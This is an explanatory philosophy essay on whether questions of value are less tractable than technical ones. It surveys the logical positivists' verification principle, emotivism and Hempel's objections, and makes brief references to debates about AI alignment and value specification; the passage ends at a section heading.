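# Are questions of value less tractable than technical questions?

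## What does it mean to call a question less tractable?

A question is tractable when effort reliably brings an answer nearer. Many people think technical questions are tractable and questions of value are not. On this view, engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand, but whether the city should have built it is a matter of opinion. A technical question is a question in mathematics, natural science or engineering that has an accepted method for checking an answer. A value-laden question is one whose answer includes or presupposes a claim that something is good, bad, right, wrong, better or worse. The contrast is very old, and it was sharpest among the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who tied factual meaning to possible observation.

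In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates gives an early version of this claim. He says that people can settle a disagreement about number by calculating, about size by measuring, and about weight by using a scale. The differences that make people enemies concern justice, goodness and honour, where they have no such procedure. Socrates claims only that people lack a way of ending these quarrels. He spends the dialogue looking for the right account of piety, which suggests that he thinks there could be one.

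Some American schoolchildren learn the stronger view that all moral claims are opinions, including the claim that copying homework is wrong. Levine's *why we miseducate children to think of values as opinions* discusses a second-grade lesson that defines a fact as something people can test or prove and an opinion as whatever "someone thinks, feels, or believes". The philosopher Justin McBrayer, whose son was learning this distinction at school, noticed that the same school insisted that cheating really is wrong.

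The contrast also turns up in arguments about AI alignment, the effort to build artificial intelligence systems whose goals fit the values they are meant to serve. In a long exchange under *How to store human values on a computer*, a post that was on the forum LessWrong by November 2022, the poster asked whether alignment is an engineering problem or one for the humanities and philosophy. A commenter answered that it is engineering, and saw "essentially zero room for the humanities in AI alignment", because fuzzy thinking and a lack of rigour would get in the way. Beren (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, suspects that this attitude is part of why researchers have much to say about how to align a machine to any goal at all but far less about human values, which sound like a "wishy-washy" subject. A writer in the magazine Naked Punch makes the opposite complaint, faulting the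 AI company Anthropic, which trains its models on a written constitution, for ignoring a century of humanities scholarship on constitutions.

### Five things the claim can mean

Someone who calls questions of value intractable may have any of these in mind:

1. The question has no answer.
2. Its words are too unclear to fix an answer.
3. It has an answer, but the answer is hard to find.
4. People can find an answer but cannot verify it, that is, establish that it is correct.
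5. Somebody has verified the answer, and people still disagree.

Some of these exclude each other, since a question with no answer cannot also have an answer that is hard to find. None of them entails the one below it.

A question can be clearly worded and still have no answer. For example, no number answers "What is the largest prime number?" because there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved this by showing that if you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that is missing from the list.

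In ethics, people who say that a question has no answer usually rely on a view about what moral sentences do. Noncognitivism is the view that they express attitudes or prescriptions and do not describe facts. On a simple version, "cheating is wrong" is like a boo, which is neither true nor false. Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state beliefs, which can be true or false. McBrayer takes this view in a 2015 New York Times essay, which The Aquila Report reposted as *Why Our Children Don't Think There Are Moral Facts*. He writes that claims about value are true or false like any others, and that some are supported by evidence while others are not. Moral realism is the stronger view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A cognitivist can reject realism, for instance by holding that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them fail.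 Philosophers also use the broader term "normative" for any claim about what people ought to do, believe or value. "You should proportion your belief to the evidence" is normative, though few would call it a moral rule.

Another complaint is that a question's words are unclear. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) makes this complaint about words like "freedom", which two people may understand in entirely different ways and which come with no guidance on when they apply. It finds such words in the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which included an instruction to choose the response that best supported freedom, equality and brotherhood. But unclear words do not always make a question slow to answer. In an example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round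 the squirrel if "round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to one side of it, then behind. Once the speakers say which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to investigate.

The commenter who wanted the humanities kept out of alignment seems to have been thinking, at least in part, of unclear words. An earlier reply in the same exchange had objected that the post's proposal amounted to telling the computer to do good things and not bad ones. That objection is fair, but answering it requires somebody to say what the good things are, and it is hard to see how engineers could do that without doing some philosophy. A better argument for the engineering view, also made in the exchange, is that a machine might understand human morality perfectly and still pursue some other goal. If so, the urgent problem is to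 make the machine care about morality, but this does not show whether questions of value have answers.

### Finding an answer and verifying it

Arithmetic has clear examples of answers that are slow to find but quick to check. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest, held around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator, which means writing it as a product of smaller whole numbers. The obvious method is trial division, which means dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) up to the square root of the number, here just under 90. The first 22 primes all leave a remainder. The 23rd is 83, and 8,051 ÷ 83 = 97. Checking that answer takes only one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

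The slowness comes from trial division, though, and another method factors 8,051 quickly. Pomerance suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem in time. The trick was to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. This is quick only because both factors are close to the square root of 8,051, and few numbers have factors like that.

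With bigger numbers the gap between finding and checking becomes enormous. In April 1994, as Janeba (1994), in *Factoring Challenge Conquered*, recounts, an international group met a challenge that had stood for 17 years by splitting RSA-129, a number of 129 digits, into two primes. A column in Scientific American had once estimated that the number would be safe for 40 quadrillion years. The two primes have 64 and 65 digits, so checking the product by long multiplication takes about 4,000 single-digit multiplications and a good deal of adding. That is a miserable weekend with a pencil, and a computer does it at once. (Showing that the two factors are themselves prime takes a further test.)

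A factorisation can be checked without knowing how it was found. Pomerance points out that once a method has produced a supposed factor, anybody can test it, so nobody needs a proof that the method works in general. Multiplying the factors of RSA-129 would confirm them even if someone had guessed them. The difficulty of finding factors also changes over time. In 1970 mathematicians could barely factor "hard" numbers of 20 digits, and by 1990 the record was 116. So saying only that moral questions are hard to answer leaves open whether they will stay hard, and whether anyone would recognise the answer.

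Verification and agreement can also occur without each other. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, the American pragmatist Charles Peirce tied truth to agreement by defining it as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to reach in the end. Yet he granted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and could conceivably lead the whole human race to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the race lasted. Everyone would then agree on something that nobody had verified. The opposite case is more familiar, since a few people still deny that the earth is round even though this has been verified.

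Mathematics has milder examples of people agreeing on a claim before anyone has proved it. Pomerance's estimate of how many steps certain factoring methods need assumes that some of the numbers involved behave like randomly chosen ones. Nobody had proved this when he wrote, and he called the estimate a conjecture. He had already used the reasoning behind it to design a faster method.

In practice, people usually reason up the list of five, from persistent disagreement to the conclusion that there is no answer. Econlib's *Hopefully you can’t separate facts from opinions…* criticises a quiz by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, for this inference. Pew had classed the claim that illegal immigration is a very big problem for the country as opinion. The article replies that rival analysts disagree about it as physicists disagree about physics, and that there are still facts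 when people dispute them. "A very big problem" sounds value-laden, so the claim may not be purely factual, but disagreement alone still doesn't show that a question has no answer.

People make a similar mistake when they infer "there is no fact of the matter" from "nobody can prove it". McBrayer objects, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, that if a fact requires proof, then whether something is a fact depends on who is trying to prove it, and E = mc² is a fact for a physicist but not for McBrayer. This objection works against the classroom definition, but not against someone who asks only that some evidence could in principle bear on a claim.

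### Hard subjects, soft subjects and the humanities

Mumford (2013), in *Soft or Hard?*, thinks that the subjects people call hard, such as physics and chemistry, are if anything easier than the humanities, which people call soft. He tentatively suggests that a subject counts as hard when it is abstract and formal and has determinate answers. As a philosophy student, he found formal logic the simplest subject on offer because it had right and wrong answers and he could get full marks. He says he could learn the periodic table by rote in a day, but in history there can always be new evidence or a new theory. A reader objected in a comment on the post that the hard work in mathematics and logic is building new theories, not solving exercises. The reader has a point, because Mumford compares learning settled chemistry with doing unsettled history. A question can also have a determinate answer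 and still be difficult. For example, nobody could find the prime factors of the number RSA-129 for 17 years.

Only some of Mumford's examples of soft questions are about value. He lists what is good, whether the Mona Lisa is more beautiful than the Venus de Milo, what caused the First World War, and what Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* truly means. Questions about goodness and beauty are value-laden. The question about the war is not, unless the person asking wants to know who was to blame, and a reading of Conrad need not praise or condemn anything. The phrase "ethics and the humanities" also combines value questions with other kinds. Much of history and philology, the study of texts and their languages, makes no value claim. For example, a scholar can date a manuscript or restore a damaged line without judging whether anything is good.

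The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, an entry on the Oxford historian of ideas, illustrates the difference with two questions. "What is the purpose of human life?" is a philosophical question, while "What did Luther believe was the purpose of life?" is a historical one. A historian can look for the answer to the second in Luther's writings without having any view on the purpose of life.

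Berlin himself divided questions differently. In a 1962 Sunday Times article, which the teaching site UEFAP reprints as *The Subject Matter of Philosophy*, he sorted them by whether people know how to look for the answer. People answer empirical questions by observation and formal ones, such as "What is the cube root of 729?", by calculation. He put questions that come with no hint of a method in a third group. This group includes some questions of value, but also "What is a number?", which concerns the foundations of mathematics. Questions of value are therefore not the only ones that lack an accepted method.

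### Four sample questions

The five complaints apply very differently to different questions. The table covers four questions: what the factors of a given large number are; what a historical figure, such as Luther, did on a day that left no record; who wrote a text of disputed authorship; and whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed animals.

| Question | No answer? | Words too unclear? | Hard to find? | Impossible to verify? | Disagreement after verification? |
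|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a large number | No | No | Often | No | Hardly ever |
| The unrecorded day | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless evidence turns up | Does not arise |
| The disputed text | No | Sometimes | Often | Depends on what survives | Possible |
| Eating factory-farmed animals | Yes, if simple noncognitivism is right | In part | Yes, if there is an answer | Philosophers disagree | Only if somebody has verified an answer |

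The question of what Luther did on the unrecorded day is clear and has an answer, but we lack the evidence to find it. Peirce considered cases like this, among them the lost books of the ancients, and called it unphilosophical to suppose that inquiry would never reach the answer if it went on long enough. He pointed out that people had learned what the stars are made of, which nobody would have expected. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because starlight was still arriving for scientists to analyse. If every trace of Luther's day has gone, further research cannot recover what he did. But nobody can be sure that every trace has gone, since an undiscovered letter might still turn up.

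The question of who wrote a disputed text is more tractable, since the text itself is evidence. It is hard partly because "wrote" may cover dictating a letter, revising someone else's draft or supplying a speech that a secretary wrote up. Once scholars have settled which they mean, they can compare style, vocabulary and manuscripts to show that one candidate is more probable than another, though the result is seldom as final as the answer to a multiplication.

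Some of the obscurity in the question about factory farming is easy to remove by specifying whether it concerns eating the meat or paying for it, and whether it concerns everyone or only people who have other food. Some of what remains is empirical, such as what pigs and hens feel in confinement and whether one shopper's choice changes how many animals farmers raise. A person could know all of that and still ask whether eating the meat is wrong. People who disagree about this often also disagree about what would count as showing it, whereas historians know exactly what sort of document they would need to settle the question about Luther's day. Noncognitivists hold that there is no fact to show about whether eating the meat is wrong.

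## How did the logical positivists separate factual questions from questions of value?

Logical positivism began in Vienna in the early 1920s, when the philosopher Moritz Schlick took up a chair at the university and a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists started meeting around him. They called themselves the Vienna Circle. Ayer (1959), in his introduction to *Logical Positivism*, an anthology of writings by the Circle and its allies, says it was at first more a club than a movement, but by 1929 it was publishing a manifesto and holding congresses. Its members included Rudolf Carnap, who worked mainly on logic, and Otto Neurath, an economist and sociologist. A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher, attended the meetings in 1933 and popularised the Circle's views in Britain with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936).

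The logical positivists wanted a test for whether a sentence can be true or false, mainly so that they could get rid of metaphysics. They concluded that value judgments also fail this test, so they held that questions of value have no answers, rather than answers that are hard to find.

### Hume's fork and Wittgenstein's big book

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had divided everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact, a division philosophers call Hume's fork. Relations of ideas include the truths of arithmetic, which people can discover just by thinking and cannot deny without contradiction. Matters of fact, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, could have been otherwise, and people learn about them from experience. At the end of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume advised his readers to burn any book of theology or metaphysics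 that contained neither reasoning about number and quantity nor reasoning from experience. Ayer quotes this passage as an excellent statement of the positivist position. The "logical" in "logical positivism" refers to the symbolic logic of Frege, Peano and Russell, which the Circle added.

In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume also noticed that writers on morality begin with sentences about what is the case and then slip into sentences about what ought to be, without explaining how the second kind follows from the first. For example, "pigs suffer in narrow crates" does not entail "people ought not to keep pigs in narrow crates". The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that people ought not to cause such suffering, but that premise also contains an "ought".

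The remark is about deduction and doesn't show that moral claims are never true. We can't deduce that hedgehogs hibernate from premises that have nothing to do with hedgehogs, but they do hibernate. To reach the positivists' conclusion, we also need the fork and the claim that "ought" sentences belong on neither side of it. Hume may not have accepted that claim. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find only motives, passions and thoughts, and no vice, until you look into your own breast and find a feeling of disapproval, which he called a matter of fact.

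Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) greatly influenced the Circle, made a similar point in a lecture on ethics in Cambridge in 1929. He imagined someone who knew every movement of every body and every state of mind of everyone who had ever lived, and who wrote all of this in a book. The book would describe a murder in complete detail, including the victim's pain and the anger of people who heard about it. But Wittgenstein held that it would contain no ethical judgment, and nothing that logically implied one.

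Some sentences in the book could still use the word "good". Wittgenstein allowed that "he is a good runner" may just mean that a man covers a certain distance in a certain time, and that "this is the right road" may mean that the road leads where you want to go. He called these relative judgments of value. If you tell a man he plays tennis badly, he can reply that he doesn't want to play any better, and we accept that. If a liar gives the same reply, we tell him he ought to want to behave better. Wittgenstein thought that no list of facts could include this absolute "ought".

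A moral realist can reply that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If some actions really are wrong, then a book that lists every fact must include their wrongness, and a book that describes only movements and states of mind is incomplete. Wittgenstein's example describes a world without moral facts, but we still need a reason to think our world is like that. The positivists tried to provide one with their test of meaning.

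### How the sorting works

Carnap set out the test in "The Elimination of Metaphysics through Logical Analysis of Language" (1932), which *Logical Positivism* reprints in translation, and Ayer gave the best-known English version four years later. To sort a sentence, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. Ask whether the sentence is true or false by virtue of its meaning or logical form alone. If so, it is analytic. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true in this way, and "some bachelors are married" is false in this way. Carnap put the whole of logic and mathematics here, and held that such sentences say nothing about reality.
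2. If it is not analytic, ask whether any possible observation would bear on its truth. If so, the sentence is empirical, and scientists can investigate whether it is true.
3. If no possible observation would bear on it, the sentence states nothing, and is neither true nor false.

The rule behind these steps is the verification principle, under which a sentence can be true or false only if it is analytic or some possible observation would bear on its truth. Analytic sentences pass this test, but on this view they have no factual meaning because they give no information about the world. Carnap's wording was stricter, since he held that the meaning of a statement lies in the method of verifying it. Ayer required only that some observation be relevant, because nobody can test every sample of arsenic and so conclusively verify that arsenic is poisonous. Both versions soon met objections, including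 that the principle fails its own test.

Carnap thought that a sentence could be meaningless in two ways. It might contain a word without a meaning. Suppose somebody invents the word "teavy" and says that some things are teavy and others are not, but cannot tell us how to find out which are which. Then "this table is teavy" states nothing, whatever images the speaker associates with the word. Or the sentence might combine meaningful words in a way that makes no sense, like "Caesar is a prime number". Whether a number is prime depends on which numbers divide it, and division does not apply to people.

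Carnap distinguished statements that fail the test, which are meaningless, from statements that are false. Fairy tales conflict with experience, so he counted them as false but meaningful. The same goes for claims about a god with a body who lives on Mount Olympus, because someone could climb the mountain and check. Carnap objected to the word "God" only when metaphysicians used it for something beyond all possible experience.

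Carnap dealt with ethics in part of a paragraph, using a dilemma. Either people who use the word "good" can give an empirical criterion for it or they can't. If a politician calls a new law good and explains that she means it reduces burglary, she has made a factual claim that police records can help to check, but Carnap says it is not a value judgment. If instead no observation would count for or against what she says, then by Carnap's test she has not stated anything. He concluded that it is "altogether impossible to make a statement that expresses a value judgment".

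The first half of this dilemma is easier to resist. Carnap assumes that a claim stops being a value judgment once observations bear on it. But someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims may say that facts about the victims bear on a claim that is still a moral one. Carnap supports his assumption by pointing out that even the philosophers who believed in objective values agreed that nobody could verify them empirically. That argument works only against opponents who grant that values can't be verified this way.

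On Carnap's view, "8,051 is 83 times 97" is analytic, and so is the corresponding sentence about a 129-digit number, however long it takes to find the factors. What Luther did on a day that left no record is an empirical question, because anybody in the room could have watched him. Who wrote a disputed text is an empirical question for much the same reason.

The empirical parts of the question about eating factory-farmed animals, such as what the animals are like and what effects buying the meat has, pass the test. "Eating the meat is wrong" is not analytic, since people who deny it don't contradict themselves. A survey could show whether eating the meat is unpopular in this country, but hardly anybody who asks whether it is wrong is asking that. Carnap and Ayer hold that once we have answered the empirical parts, there is nothing left to find out.

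This classification separates some technical questions from each other and groups some with non-technical ones. A question about prime numbers is analytic, while a question about whether a bridge will stand is empirical, like the question about Luther.

### Questions that nobody could ever answer

In *Unanswerable Questions*, Schlick (1935) explains why the positivists thought the first three questions have answers and the last part of the fourth does not. He starts with three questions that people will almost certainly never answer: what Plato was doing at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday, what Homer weighed when he began the *Iliad*, and whether a three-inch, fish-shaped piece of silver lies on the far side of the moon.

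Schlick says that answering these questions is empirically impossible, meaning that only the facts happen to prevent it. Either nobody kept notes on Plato's birthday or the notes were lost. Schlick was sure that humans would never travel round the moon, but he attributed this only to its distance and lack of air. (Three astronauts went round it in 1968, so his forecast was wrong, but the flight illustrates his distinction.) He counts even a law of nature as an empirical obstacle, provided we can say how the law would have to be different for us to get the answer.

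Schlick argues that no question is unanswerable in principle, that is, logically impossible to answer. To explain what a question means, he says, we have to describe how someone would find the answer. We know what it means to ask about Homer's weight because we know how to weigh people. But nobody can describe a way to do something logically impossible. So if a question were logically impossible to answer, nobody could explain what it meant, and it would be just a string of words with a question mark after it. Schlick's example is "What is the nature of time?" He says that unless the person asking can say what would count as an answer, the question is like "How much does philosophy weigh?"

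Schlick counts life after death as a real question, because one way to find out whether you survive death is to die. An editor who republished the essay in 1999 objected that if you don't survive, you will be unable to notice. The objection seems right, though Schlick also thought that scientific observations could in principle bear on the question.

Carnap used similar reasoning against people who thought that human knowledge is too limited for metaphysics and that a being with perfect knowledge might have the answers. He replied that even an omniscient being cannot answer a question that nobody has managed to ask. Such a being could teach us, for example, the proof of a theorem or a new law of nature, which we could check for ourselves, just as a blind person can test the whole of physics. But if it told us something we had no way of testing, Carnap thought we would not understand it.

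Positivism is therefore surprisingly optimistic about knowledge. It holds that every real question can in principle be answered, and that when people cannot verify an answer, the cause is always bad luck, such as a lost letter. But it reaches this conclusion by refusing to count anything that seems unanswerable in principle as a question. The conclusion also depends on the claim that explaining a question always means describing a way to answer it. Schlick admits that he has no room to prove this claim and only sketches his reasons. People who think they understand "Is it wrong to eat meat?" without knowing how to settle it have some reason to doubt him.

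### Emotivism

If "stealing is wrong" states nothing, then people who say it must be doing something else. Carnap had already suggested that metaphysicians express an attitude to life, but less well than composers do, and he called metaphysicians "musicians without musical ability". Emotivism, a kind of noncognitivism, is the similar view that moral sentences express the speaker's feelings and serve to influence other people's.

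According to Ayer, someone who tells you "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds no further fact and works much like a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks. Ayer held that the general statement "Stealing money is wrong" has no factual content, so it is neither true nor false.

Ayer thinks that moral sentences express disapproval without reporting it, as a groan expresses pain without describing it. His view differs from subjectivism, which holds that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", a statement about the speaker that would be false if the speaker secretly approved. The philosopher G. E. Moore had objected that subjectivism makes moral disagreement impossible. If one person says that thrift is a virtue and another that it is a vice, and each is only describing their own feelings, both may be right.

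Ayer saw that his own view has a similar consequence, since two people who state nothing cannot contradict each other. He accepted it, and claimed that people never really argue about questions of value. When they seem to, he said, they are arguing about the facts, such as what somebody's motives were or what an action led to. They hope that the other person will share their attitude once they agree on the facts. If the other person has had a different moral upbringing and still disagrees after accepting all the facts, Ayer thinks there is no argument left to give, and people resort to abuse.

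Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who owed more to Moore and to Wittgenstein's later work than to the Vienna Circle, gave a better account of disagreement. His 1937 paper "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms", also in *Logical Positivism*, sets three requirements for an adequate account of "good". People must be able to disagree intelligently about whether something is good, someone who recognises that a thing is good must thereby become more inclined to act in its favour, and scientific method alone must not be enough to settle whether it is good. If "good" meant "desired by me", one person who called a thing good and another who called it bad would not be disagreeing. If it meant "approved by most people", we could settle moral questions by taking a vote, and someone could admit that a thing was good without being drawn to it at all.

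Stevenson thinks definitions like these go wrong because they treat moral judgments as descriptions of what people want, when their main use is to change what people want. He compares this to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. A word can change what people want because it has emotive meaning, a lasting tendency to produce feelings in those who hear it. "Old maid" and "elderly spinster" apply to the same women, but the first is more likely to offend them. "Good" has a pleasant emotive meaning, so "this is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well". The paraphrase is only approximate, because nobody can come to like something by obeying an order.

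He then distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, one person believes something that the other disbelieves, as often happens in science. In a disagreement in attitude, they want different things and neither is content to let the difference remain. (In 1937 Stevenson called this disagreement in "interest", but he later changed the word.) In his example, one person wants to go to the cinema and a friend wants to hear a symphony. The first mentions that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, and the friend answers that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. Each states a fact, hoping to change what the other wants. Disagreements in attitude often rest on disagreements in belief, and to that extent evidence can resolve them.

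Sometimes evidence cannot settle a disagreement about value. Stevenson imagines two people arguing about whether a public dole, a payment to the unemployed, would be good. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, or perhaps one is poor and the other rich. They might agree about all the dole's consequences and still disagree about whether to have it. Stevenson says that no rational method could then settle the dispute, but that the sympathetic person could still move the other to care about the poor by describing their suffering. Stevenson does not scorn this kind of persuasion, because he thinks it is how people's characters grow.

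Stevenson explains better than Ayer why moral disputes feel like real disagreements and why people bring evidence to them. On his account, effort can bring people closer to agreement on many moral questions, even though there is no fact about goodness for them to discover. But he has trouble separating good reasons from effective ones. If a reason is whatever changes what the other person wants, then falsely claiming that Garbo is on at the Bijou gives them as good a reason to go as a true claim would, as long as they believe it. His examples also show only that a disagreement could survive full agreement on the facts, not how often this happens. Emotivism also faces a logical objection about moral sentences inside longer ones, such as "if stealing is wrong, then...".

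### Ethics and history as sciences

The logical positivists of the Vienna Circle did not separate fact from nonsense by dividing the hard sciences from the humanities, though people sometimes summarise their view that way. "Hard" and "soft" are later shorthand. Schlick's essay does not discuss ethics, and he had already published a book on the subject, but the essay's 1999 editor took it to reject ethical concerns implicitly.

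The first chapter of that book, "What Is the Aim of Ethics?", is also in *Logical Positivism*. In it, Schlick says that if ethical questions have meaning, they have answers, and ethics is a science. He compares it to optics, which began with light, something everybody could recognise, and went on to explain it. A student of ethics likewise begins with what people actually call good. By comparing cases, he can formulate rules for which features an action must have for people to call it good, then look for more general rules that cover those. He may end up with a single most general rule, several, or different ones for different peoples, and Schlick complains that philosophers have hardly considered the last two possibilities.

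Schlick insists that moral rules only record what people value. We can justify a lower rule by a higher one, but it is senseless to ask for a justification of the highest rule, because there is nothing above it to appeal to. We can still ask why people value what they do. For Schlick, the central question of ethics is "Why does man act morally?", which belongs to psychology, and he saw nothing wrong with making ethics a part of psychology. A more traditional moral philosopher will answer that Schlick has changed the subject, since someone who wonders whether to eat meat is not asking why people disapprove of it.

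Neurath went further in bringing human affairs into science. In "Sociology and Physicalism", another essay in the anthology, he argued for a unified science, a single system of statements about things in space and time whose laws scientists can combine to make predictions. To predict how a forest fire will spread, for example, you need to know about the weather and whether people will try to put the fire out. He therefore rejected any division between the natural sciences and the "moral sciences", a term used in the German-speaking world for roughly the humanities and social sciences. He asked whether one kind of scholar was supposed to study slavery and warfare among ants, and another kind the same institutions among human beings.

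Neurath accepted history as a science even though historians cannot predict particular events. He granted that nobody could have foreseen Napoleon's Russian campaign, but pointed out that nobody can foresee the path of a sheet of paper in the wind either, and meteorology is still a science. However, he set strict conditions for historians. They could speak of the "spirit of the age" only if they meant things like forms of worship, fashions and styles of building. They could use their own experience to work out how people in the past had felt, but he counted this as ordinary induction, not a special power of empathy.

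So the popular summary is wrong about history but less wrong about criticism. On this view, scholars are doing science when they date a poem but not when they call it beautiful, because Carnap's verdict on "good" also applies to "beautiful."

Members of the Circle also disagreed about ethics. Schlick kept the name "ethics" for the study of what people value and why, and put motives at the centre of it. Neurath thought ethics was a leftover from the study of God's commands, and that without God a "command in itself" made as little sense as a neighbour without neighbours. He was willing to replace it with "felicitology", the study of which ways of living make people happy. He distrusted motives because he thought we can use social conditions to predict what groups will do much better than we can predict the reasons they will give. Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* ends by telling readers to be silent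 about what they cannot speak of. Neurath disliked this ending because, although he agreed that people should be silent, he denied that there was anything to be silent about.

### Carnap's optatives

Carnap later softened his language. In notes added to the 1932 essay for the anthology, he explained that by "meaningless" he had meant without cognitive meaning, the kind that makes a sentence true or false, and that he had never denied that such sentences express something. Uebel (2025), in *Sociopolitical Engagement and Scientific Value Freedom*, quotes Carnap's recollection that the Circle used to distinguish conditional value statements from absolute ones. A conditional value statement says that an action is good as a means to some aim, and Carnap counted it as empirical even though it contains the word "good". An absolute one says that the action is good in itself, and he thought it asserted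 nothing. The distinction closely resembles the one Wittgenstein drew with his runner and his liar.

This separation still lets scientists study the factual parts of value-laden questions. In 1934 Carnap wrote that they can test whether prayers prevent hailstorms and find out what economic or cultural consequences an institution has. But he held that they cannot prove that anyone should be for or against socialism, a stance he regarded as a practical attitude. Neurath had similarly written in 1913 that once people agree on a principle for judging how a society distributes wealth, they can investigate scientifically which arrangement fits it best, although there may not always be a single answer.

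Carnap later called absolute value statements "pure optatives", after the grammatical form that expresses a wish, as in "May there be peace". According to *Carnap's Noncognitivism* (2024), a chapter on how his views developed, he thought a value statement should express what would satisfy a person in the long run, rather than a passing wish. The person should first have considered what the statement implies and what acting on it would bring about. In a 1929 lecture at the Bauhaus design school, he said that science should serve as a signpost in matters of value but not as a leader. But he thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, reason perfectly and still differ in their optatives.

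A manuscript of his from 1958 shows how this could happen. A person gives each possible future history of the world, W, a value V(W). The evidence, including the fact that the person takes a certain action, gives each W a probability. To assess the action, you multiply the value of each history by its probability and add up the results, and then you choose the action with the highest total:

total for an action = sum over all W of V(W) × probability of W given that action

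Suppose Stevenson's two people agree that a dole has an 80% chance of relieving hunger, that it will raise taxes whether or not it works, and that without it hunger and taxes will stay as they are. The sympathetic person gives the value 10 to relief with higher taxes, 0 to hunger with higher taxes, and 2 to leaving things as they are. The dole scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 2. The other person gives the same outcomes 3, 0 and 5, so the dole scores 2.4, which is less than 5. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic. If they had started with different probabilities, evidence could have brought them closer together, but Carnap's formula does not determine what values to put in.

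Carnap did not conclude that philosophers should stay out of politics. He recalled that everyone in the Circle took a strong interest in political events, though they discussed them privately, and that nearly all saw science as one of the best tools for improving human life. He favoured some form of socialism, and in 1934 he wrote of a struggle against superstition, traditional morality and the exploitation of workers. Neurath had taken part in the revolutionary government in Munich at the end of the First World War. Ayer remembered him as the only member conspicuously active in politics, but the 1929 manifesto, which Carnap and Neurath wrote with the mathematician Hans Hahn, linked the Circle's outlook to the reform of schools and economic life.

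Some later philosophers have complained that noncognitivism puts political values beyond discussion. Uebel replies that it only stops people from claiming that science or pure reason has settled the matter for everyone, so they have to deliberate together. Neurath could argue that reorganising the economy would probably improve workers' lives and recommend it to anybody who wanted that, but he could not show that people ought to want it.

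The German sociologist Hans Freyer, a friend of Carnap's in the early 1920s, also thought that values rest on an inner voice and not on knowledge, but he concluded that a leader should impose his own values on the people by propaganda, which he called a "noble fraud". *Carnap's Noncognitivism* argues that Carnap's philosophy rules this out, because it requires people to examine the consequences of their aims instead of hiding them. But "people ought to examine the consequences of their aims" is a value judgment, so by Carnap's test it is neither true nor false. Carnap could therefore oppose Freyer and expose the fraud to its victims, but he could not say that Freyer was mistaken if Freyer was right about the facts.

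## Does the positivists' test of meaning work?

Carnap and Ayer concluded that moral judgments are neither true nor false because such judgments fail the verification principle, so their conclusion depends on that principle. A satisfactory version would have to count the sentences of science and everyday life as meaningful while rejecting those of metaphysics. In *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950), reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, Carl Hempel, a philosopher from an allied group in Berlin, reviewed the attempts to write one. He sympathised with the project but found that one version after another accepted too many sentences or too few.

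### Laws, unicorns and solvents

Under the strictest version, which requires conclusive verification, a sentence has factual meaning only if some finite set of observation sentences would entail it. For Hempel, an observation sentence attributes to a particular object a feature that somebody could observe directly in suitable circumstances. "This apple is red" is one, and so is "the largest dinosaur in the New York museum had a blue tongue", even though nobody can check it now.

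This version rules out scientific laws as meaningless, since nobody can test every sample of arsenic to prove that arsenic is poisonous. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic*, reports that some positivists accepted this and called laws nonsense, but essentially important nonsense. He thought the word "important" was a hedge.

Suppose we require conclusive falsification instead, so that a sentence has meaning only if some finite set of observations would entail that it is false. Laws now seem to pass, since one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "there is at least one unicorn" fails, because however many fields we search without finding one, there could still be a unicorn somewhere else.

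Both versions also count some sentences as meaningful but their denials as meaningless. Under the first version, "There is a unicorn" has meaning because one sighting would conclusively verify it, but "There are no unicorns" has none because nothing would conclusively verify it. Hempel found this intolerable, because if a sentence is true or false, its denial must be too.

An obvious repair is to accept a sentence if it meets either requirement. *Verificationism* (2011), a University of Notre Dame course handout, explains why this still excludes sentences that combine "every" with "some". Hempel's example is "for every substance there is a solvent". We cannot verify it conclusively, because there may always be another substance to test. We cannot refute it conclusively either, because we would have to try every possible solvent to show that nothing dissolves a given substance. Claims about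 electrons are another problem, because observations can support them without entailing them.

Hempel also found that a sentence can pass the test even if part of it is meaningless. His example of a meaningless part was "the Absolute is perfect", where "the Absolute" is some metaphysicians' name for ultimate reality. If we can verify "this apple is red", we can verify "this apple is red or the Absolute is perfect", since whatever establishes the first part establishes the whole. Under the falsification version, "all swans are white and the Absolute is perfect" also passes, because a black swan would refute it.

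Hempel qualified this last objection in remarks written for the anthology. "A" entails "A or B" only if B is a statement, something true or false, and a positivist will deny that "the Absolute is perfect" is one. He thought his other objections were enough to defeat both versions.

### Ayer's two definitions

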